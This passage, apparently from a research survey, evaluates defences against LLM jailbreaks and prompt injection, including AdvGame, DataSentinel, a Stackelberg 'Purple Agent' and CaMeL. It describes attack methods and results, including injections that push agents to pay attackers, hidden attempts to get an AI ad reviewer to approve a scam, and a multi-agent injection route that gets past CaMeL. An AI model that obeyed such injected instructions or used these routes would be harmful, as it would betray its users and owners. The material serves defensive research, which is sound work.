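| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvGame | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% | 9.7% | 69.9% |

AdvGame is much stronger than Self-RedTeam against readable attacks and about equal to it against GCG. Its developers left unreadable attacks out of the game, reasoning that other filters can catch them. The Llama version also fails to answer 30% of the harmless requests, so part of its resistance may come from refusing too much. Success rates from different papers aren't directly comparable. PAIR succeeded against Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5-7B 37.2% of the time in this study but 18.5% in the other, where PAIR also succeeded less often against the original model.

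Tests on fixed attacks help to separate the causes of the improvement on Qwen2.5-7B. HarmBench and DAN are two more sets of jailbreaks.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame trained on numerical scores | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| AdvGame, main version | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Main version, attacker not trained to jailbreak | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
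| Main version, judge scores replies one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Main version, no running average | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The second row is the closest to Self-RedTeam, but it uses separate models and non-zero-sum rewards. It does better on all three sets, though we can't tell from this comparison which of the two changes helped. Training the attacker also helped, but less than comparing replies in pairs or using the running average, so an evaluator shouldn't credit the game itself with the whole improvement.

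### A Stackelberg game with free blocking

Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, model a jailbreak as a conversation that ends in one of three ways:

| Outcome | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 1 | −1 |
| Safe answer | 0 | 0 |
| Blocked | 0 | 0 |

In each round, the defender commits to a response, then the attacker sees it and chooses the next prompt. Blocking a message and answering it safely have the same payoff, so a defender can get the best possible score by blocking every message. The 2004 spam game avoided this by penalizing the defender for blocking legitimate mail. Han and Zhu don't add such a penalty elsewhere, and they don't test harmless prompts.

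Their defence, the Purple Agent, simulates an attacker and doesn't retrain the language model. It records prompts that caused a jailbreak. It also tries possible follow-ups to safe prompts and records any that would have caused one. It then blocks every new prompt whose meaning is close to that of a recorded prompt.

On the model DeepSeek-V3, the stronger of two simulated attackers produced these results, averaged over five runs:

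| Prompts allowed | Jailbreaks without the defence | Jailbreaks with it | Jailbreaks with it, per prompt allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.0 | 5.0 | 10% |
| 100 | 46.4 | 17.7 | 18% |
| 200 | 79.0 | 39.4 | 20% |

The defence at least halves jailbreaks, but with the largest budget the attacker still succeeds on about one in five prompts. Han and Zhu describe the defended state as a local equilibrium, meaning that the average success rate of nearby prompts is low. A low average isn't enough for a Nash equilibrium, which depends on the attacker's best deviation. If one nearby prompt in 100 works, the average is 1%, but an attacker who finds that prompt succeeds.

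They also argue that the defence is precise because simulated threats triggered only about 10 blocks per run. But the test consisted of attacks, so it doesn't show how many ordinary users the defence would block.

### DataSentinel and the limits of its training opponent

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) uses minimax training to detect prompt injection. The detector is a language model that receives a secret key, an instruction to repeat it, and the text to be checked. If the text contains an injected instruction, the detector tends to follow that instead and leave out the key, so a missing key is treated as a sign of injection. Training makes the detector easier to hijack, which would be a weakness in an assistant but here makes injections easier to detect.

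Let ℓ(k, g(x)) be small when the detector g outputs the key k after reading text x, and let ℓ(t, f(x)) be small when the protected assistant f produces the attacker's target t. Training solves

min over g of { average of max over x′ of [ −ℓ(k, g(x′)) − α·ℓ(t, f(x′)) ] + β·average of ℓ(k, g(x)) }

The inner part searches for contaminated text x′ that the detector misses and that still controls the assistant. The last term penalises false alarms on clean text x, so flagging everything is not a solution.

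Finding the best x′ for every case would take too long, so the developers severely limited the training attacker. In each of three rounds, the attacker chose one injected task and one short string to place in front of it, and used both for all the training texts. It had 10 steps of GCG per round to improve the string, whereas Nasr and colleagues give 500 steps as typical for a single GCG attack.

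The detector still did very well in its developers' tests. It raised false alarms on at most 1% of clean texts and missed at most 7% of injections from nine existing attacks. They also tried an adaptive attacker who knew everything except the key, with 50 steps of GCG. The injected task was always to judge whether a text is positive or negative. The table gives the share of injections missed for three of the seven tasks the assistant was meant to do:

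| Assistant's task | Same method without training | Trained without an adaptive attacker | DataSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting spam | 53% | 28% | 1% |
| Detecting hate speech | 34% | 24% | 6% |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | 93% | 96% | 87% |

Training against even this limited attacker clearly helped on the first two tasks. On the third, the assistant's task and the injected task are the same, so the attacker can change the answer by adding ordinary text that contains no instruction for the detector to find. More rounds of the same training probably wouldn't help, because the training attacker always injected an instruction.

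DataSentinel was also among the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke. They report over 80% accuracy on the attacker's tasks, which isn't directly comparable to the miss rates of 0% to 6% that DataSentinel's developers reported on the other six tasks. But accuracy that high is hard to reconcile with a detector that catches nearly every adaptive injection.

### What a training opponent can certify

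As with any search for attacks, a training opponent's successes reveal real weaknesses if the judge has labelled them correctly. But a defender that resists its training opponent may still be vulnerable to other attackers. AdvGame's attacker succeeded against the finished Qwen defender 11.3% of the time, even with ten attempts per request, while GCG succeeded 25.3% of the time.

A guarantee requires solving or bounding the inner maximum. Balcan and colleagues could do this because their classifier was linear, and Chen and colleagues did it for certain insertions into PDF files. None of the language model methods discussed here does either.

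Developers can replay attackers saved from earlier rounds of training against the finished defender, in addition to running a fresh attack on it. In the two-trick game, a filter that has just switched to checking for B catches everything the latest attacker sends, but an attacker saved from the previous round, when A still worked, gets past it every time.

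## Whether the equilibrium assumptions hold for jailbreaks and prompt injections

The safety theorem for self-play and the equilibrium scores for spam and fraud filters depend on assumptions about the attacker. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that adversarial problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate since researchers moved from classifiers to language models. They list the same six difficulties for jailbreaks and prompt injections, including unlimited inputs and unreliable measures of harm. But the two threats differ a good deal on the individual assumptions. The middle column below covers injections by a third party who wants money or data, the kind closest to spam and fraud.

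| Assumption | Prompt injection for theft | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Known payoffs | Partly: the owner can estimate what a thief would gain | No: motives range from curiosity to serious harm |
| Measurable transformation cost | Partly: attempts cost money, but rewording is almost free | Partly: rewording is almost free, but it can make the answer worse |
| Listable action set | No for the wording, yes for the agent's tools | No |
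| Rational attacker | Roughly | Only some |
| Single attacker | No, but the owner can analyse each thief separately | No, but sharing makes many users resemble one |
| Fixed order of moves | Only within one release | Only within one release |
| Unique equilibrium | Not shown | Not shown |
| Agreed definition of success | Yes, if a program can check the result | No |

### What real attackers want

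Until recently, there was little evidence about who plants injections or why. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two catalogues of internet servers for phrases typical of prompt injections. They checked the matches and confirmed about 15,400 injections. Some had more than one purpose, so the counts below add up to more than 15,400.

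| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting or corrupting an AI system's output | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Exposing bots | 3,096 |
| Overriding instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Website operators had placed 78% of the injections on their own sites. Many of the injections are therefore part of a dispute between these operators and the companies that scrape their sites, which the spam model doesn't describe well. About 10% of the injections were meant to promote something, and fewer than one in 1,000 were meant to steal data.

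The search probably missed many attempts at theft. It relied on known phrases, so it would overlook an injection in unusual wording, and it didn't cover private email. Google published a similar scan in April 2026 and found mostly pranks, advertising and attempts to keep AI agents away, with a few amateurish attempts at theft. It used the same public archive of web pages, so the two studies share some gaps in coverage. But Google also found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

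Other reports describe attackers who clearly want money. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes web pages that try to make an AI agent pay the attacker, in one case $5,000. It also describes a scam ad with 24 hidden attempts to get an AI reviewer to approve it, although Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against an ad checker in real use. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found sites that push agents to make cryptocurrency payments. According to Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, criminals are now developing tools for this purpose.

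These attackers have the motive assumed in models of spam and fraud, but few seem to choose a best response. Just 54 templates account for 95% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found. When they tried real injections on 13 language models that were summarising web pages, compliance peaked at 8%, in smaller models reading plain text. It was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the structure of the web page.

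These rates are far below what adaptive attackers achieve in tests. Today's injections can help an owner forecast next month's losses, but they are a static test, and attackers have an incentive to improve. Google expects attackers to improve because agents are becoming more valuable targets and automation is making attacks cheaper.

Jailbreakers' motives are more varied. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 UK adults in 2024 who used chatbots at least once a week. About a quarter had tried jailbreaking, often out of curiosity, for fun or to find information. The survey counted anyone who had tried to get an answer after a refusal, so that quarter includes many people whom few would call attackers.

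No single payoff describes this group. Someone who enjoys the search may benefit from an attempt even when it fails, so a low success rate won't deter them. The users who could do serious harm are probably a tiny minority, so a survey of ordinary users would provide almost no information about how much a success is worth to that minority.

### What an attack costs

Rewording a prompt costs almost nothing, but a thief still has to place the injection where agents will read it, and an owner can roughly estimate what that costs.

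Suppose a thief spends $200 on a web page that 10,000 shopping agents will read, and earns $50 from each agent that complies. The thief breaks even at four successes, a rate of 0.04%, so the agents' owner can test whether the attack succeeds less often than that.

Jailbreakers can pay in another way, because a jailbreak may produce a worse answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this by making models refuse questions with known answers, such as school mathematics. They then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers and marked them. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

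tax = (accuracy without refusals or jailbreak − accuracy after jailbreak) / accuracy without refusals or jailbreak

The jailbreak tax is the percentage of a model's accuracy that is lost after a jailbreak. Accuracy after the jailbreak counts only the questions that the model answered. The tax varied widely, even among methods that got past refusals equally often. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model answering forbidden questions, had little effect on accuracy. PAIR, which rewrites the request, reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%, which would lower a model's score from 90% to about 7%.

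The tax can reverse a ranking of attacks. Suppose jailbreak A gets an answer 95% of the time with a tax of 90%, and jailbreak B gets one 40% of the time with a tax of 5%. A standard attack success rate would rank A first, but after the tax, A achieves only 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of the model's normal accuracy, while B achieves 0.40 × 0.95 = 38%.

The jailbreak tax is the closest thing jailbreaks have to a transformation cost. But an attacker who knows about the tax will choose a method that avoids it, so a high average tax shouldn't reassure an evaluator. The measurements also come from older models and from questions with a single right answer, whereas a dangerous project might need many correct steps or might tolerate some errors.

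### What the attacker can do and see

Studies of image classifiers usually limit how much an attacker may change each pixel. Rando and colleagues point out that jailbreaks have no comparable limit, because a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the input was. If the model's weights are public, an attacker can also retrain it. It is also unclear what counts as a valid attack. A user who asks a model to repeat a harmful passage gets harmful output, but learns nothing new and reveals no interesting weakness.

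Prompt injections, like jailbreaks, can use any wording, but they usually do harm through a tool. An email agent might be able to read, search, send and delete messages, and its owner can list every such action. This gives prompt injection a second, smaller action set, made up of effects instead of texts. Jailbreaks have no similar set, since the harmful effect is itself text. A user can also split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless.

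Jailbreakers and prompt injectors also get different feedback. A jailbreaker sees the model's answer within seconds and can try again. A thief who plants an injection on a web page may learn only whether the money or data arrives. If nothing arrives, the thief may not know whether the model resisted the injection or no agent read the page. A spammer who can't see the recipient's inbox has a similar problem.

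A thief who gets poor feedback from an agent can practise on a copy of the same product. An evaluator should therefore assume poor feedback only if outsiders can't buy or imitate the agent.

### Shared methods and repeated moves

Many of the earlier game models assume one attacker. There are many jailbreakers, but they share what they learn. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on which ones worked, which ran from early 2023 to 2024. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites earlier research that identified 131 jailbreak communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord.

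When users share jailbreaks, each benefits from the others' attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a reusable jailbreak. A user who tries 20 times has a 0.2% chance of finding one. If 1,000 users each try 20 times, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%, and then all of them can use it. An evaluator can therefore treat a jailbreak community as a single attacker who makes all of its members' attempts. Thieves who use prompt injections have more reason to keep a working one secret, since the developer may block it once it becomes known.

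For a single release, the developer moves first by committing to a model and its safeguards, and attackers then study them. Over a longer period there is no fixed order, because developers keep updating their systems, sometimes without announcing it. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

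An injection can also stay on a web page long after its author wrote it. If a newer model reads it, the attacker has in effect moved first, and the developer has had time to respond. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the developer in effect moves first and can't recall them, so attackers can keep adapting to the same model indefinitely.

Nobody appears to have shown that jailbreaks or prompt injections have a unique equilibrium. The uniqueness results for the email games and AdvGame rely on penalties that real attackers of language models mostly don't face. Having several equilibria wouldn't be a problem in a finite zero-sum game, because each side can play its strategy from any of them. But theft isn't zero-sum, since a victim can lose far more than the thief gains.

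### Deciding whether an attack worked

Rando and colleagues accept that the goal of a prompt injection is often clear enough to measure directly, but add that a realistic test needs a realistic set of tools. Success is harder to judge when the injection is only meant to make a summary more flattering.

Researchers have no agreed definition of harm for jailbreaks, and Rando and colleagues describe several problems with using a judge model to decide whether an answer is harmful. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless, and an attack can fool the judge as well as the model.

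The judge can also bias the results towards particular defences. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the extreme case of a defence that runs the same judge and rejects every output it labels unsafe. The measured attack success rate would be zero by definition, however many harmful answers the judge missed. An evaluator can avoid this by scoring with a judge that the defence doesn't use.

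Rando and colleagues argue that it is hard to define or test what a language model must never do, because the same knowledge can be expressed in many ways. They are responding to the view that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than errors in image classification, since a model should never give instructions for a bomb, while a classifier has to say "cat" for some images and not for others. Their argument seems right for broad categories of harm, but a narrow rule, such as never revealing one particular password, is much easier to test.

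### Testing without an equilibrium

Most of the assumptions in the table fail, but this may not matter to an evaluator. A worst-case test uses only the order of moves from the theory, with the defence fixed first. It doesn't need a unique equilibrium, an estimate of what attackers gain or an assumption that they are rational, because it covers whatever they might choose to do. This is a strong argument, and it explains why adaptive tests of language models are still informative.

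Such a test also has uses beyond predicting real attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists defence against an actual adversary as one of three common reasons for testing robustness. Another is to measure progress in machine learning, since small changes to an input can make a model fail where no person would.

Still, a worst case depends on the set of attacks considered and the measure of success. An evaluator has to state both, so two of the table's assumptions still apply in a weaker form. The evaluator has to set limits on what the attacker can do, without necessarily listing every option, and readers have to accept the definition of success. Injection tests can usually meet both conditions. Jailbreak tests often fail to meet the second, and searching for more attacks doesn't fix this.

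A worst-case test also can't show how much an owner should pay for robustness. That depends on how often attacks happen and what each one costs, so the payoffs matter again. Adversarial risk analysis can help because it needs only the owner's own estimates.

Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers say whether they are studying a real security problem or trying to advance scientific understanding. In security research, a successful attack can be valuable even if nobody can measure the harm precisely. For scientific work, they favour narrow problems with formal definitions. They also warn against treating newer models' resistance to attacks as proof of worst-case security, since it may reflect only average-case progress. Models have improved a lot since that warning, but a low success rate from a limited search still doesn't prove worst-case security.

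### Taking actions away from the attacker

Since an owner can list an agent's tools, the owner can also restrict what an injection can make the agent do with them. This removes some attacks from the attacker's action set, however they are worded, whereas a detector lowers the chance that an attack works.

The best-known example is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. It develops an idea by the programmer Simon Willison, who proposed giving the work to two language models with different powers. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the meeting time in Dana's latest email and add it to the calendar. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

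1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the time and creates a calendar entry.
2. A quarantined model reads the email and returns the time. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before each use of a tool, it checks the owner's security policies, such as a rule against sending private data to outsiders.

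If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, nothing happens, because the program has no forwarding step and the model that read the instruction can't add one. The attacker can still make the quarantined model return the wrong time. If the program handles urgent and routine emails differently, the attacker can also influence which branch runs. These threats are much smaller than control of every tool, but a false account number in a payment could be just as costly, so the security policies have to deal with such cases.

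Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL in systems where one agent passes parts of a task to others. They used 949 attacked tasks for each model and set-up. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
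| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The few attacks that got past CaMeL all worked the same way. In one task, a user wanted to send two colleagues feedback on their websites, and one of the sites contained an injection. The first agent put text from that site into its instructions to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated those instructions as a trusted request from its user, so its privileged model read the injection and added a step to the program.

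The 0.2% average understates this weakness because the test didn't specifically target it. Peters-Gill and colleagues also built an attack that exploits it, in which three agents, each protected by CaMeL, sent job applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers then proved that the weakness exists in any system of this kind with at least two agents and one source of untrusted data, if the agents can carry out flexible enough requests.

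Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and its interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. No attack succeeded against it in 4,745 attempts, but this was a static test. The design is stronger evidence because it prevents an injection from adding a step, however the attacker words it. That guarantee holds only if the interpreter has no bugs and the owner correctly marks which information is trustworthy.

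Marking data as untrusted is harder in practice than in a benchmark. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) tests FIDES, a related defence that labels data and restricts what an agent may do with it. The researchers labelled a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but the owner of a real system doesn't have a list of future attacks.

### What the restrictions cost

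CaMeL's privileged model has to write its program before it sees any data, so the program may fail on an unexpected tool result where an ordinary agent would adapt. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent, but Peters-Gill and colleagues measured a substantial loss. On 112 professional tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent reduced the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two.

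Blocking the last few attacks can make an agent much less useful. *SPA* (2026) tests an agent that plans before it acts, with and without rules on how information may flow. Without the rules, the agent completed 53.0% of tasks and attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time. With them, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29.0% of tasks. An owner who adopted the rules would give up 24 percentage points of task completion to lower the measured attack success rate by 0.4 points, although a determined attacker might have succeeded more than 0.4% of the time without them.

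Another option is to ask a person whenever a rule blocks an action. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), agents that tracked the flow of information needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer human approvals than a basic agent and completed the same share of tasks. The paper reports that, by design, no attacks succeed, but this assumes that the reviewer stops every harmful action. A reviewer who approves dozens of requests a day might miss some, so an attacker could try to make a harmful request look routine.

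A rough calculation shows when the restrictions are worthwhile. Let f be the share of tasks that contain an attack, L the loss from a successful attack and v the value of a completed task. With the average figures for CaMeL in each agent, attack success falls by 12.7 points and task completion by 21.6 points. The owner gains if

0.127·f·L > 0.216·v, or f·L > 1.7v

If a completed task is worth $1 and one task in 1,000 contains an attack, CaMeL is worth using when a successful attack would cost more than about $1,700. This estimate combines results from two benchmarks and ignores setup costs, so it is only a guide.

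For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, CaMeL causes a smaller loss in completed tasks, but its measured benefit is also smaller because attacks succeeded only 0.75% of the time on average without it. By the same calculation, the break-even loss is about $18,000. An adaptive attacker would probably succeed more often against the unprotected models, which would lower the break-even loss. An owner who decides against CaMeL because static attacks have a low success rate may therefore be making the same mistake as one who trusts a filter for that reason.

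For jailbreaks, the nearest equivalent is to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model, so that no prompt can extract it. Rando and colleagues explain that this is difficult because knowledge that helps someone build a biological weapon overlaps with ordinary biology, and because a model that fails to produce the information in a test may still contain it. An owner can read a program to confirm that it has no forwarding step, but nobody can yet inspect a model's knowledge this way.
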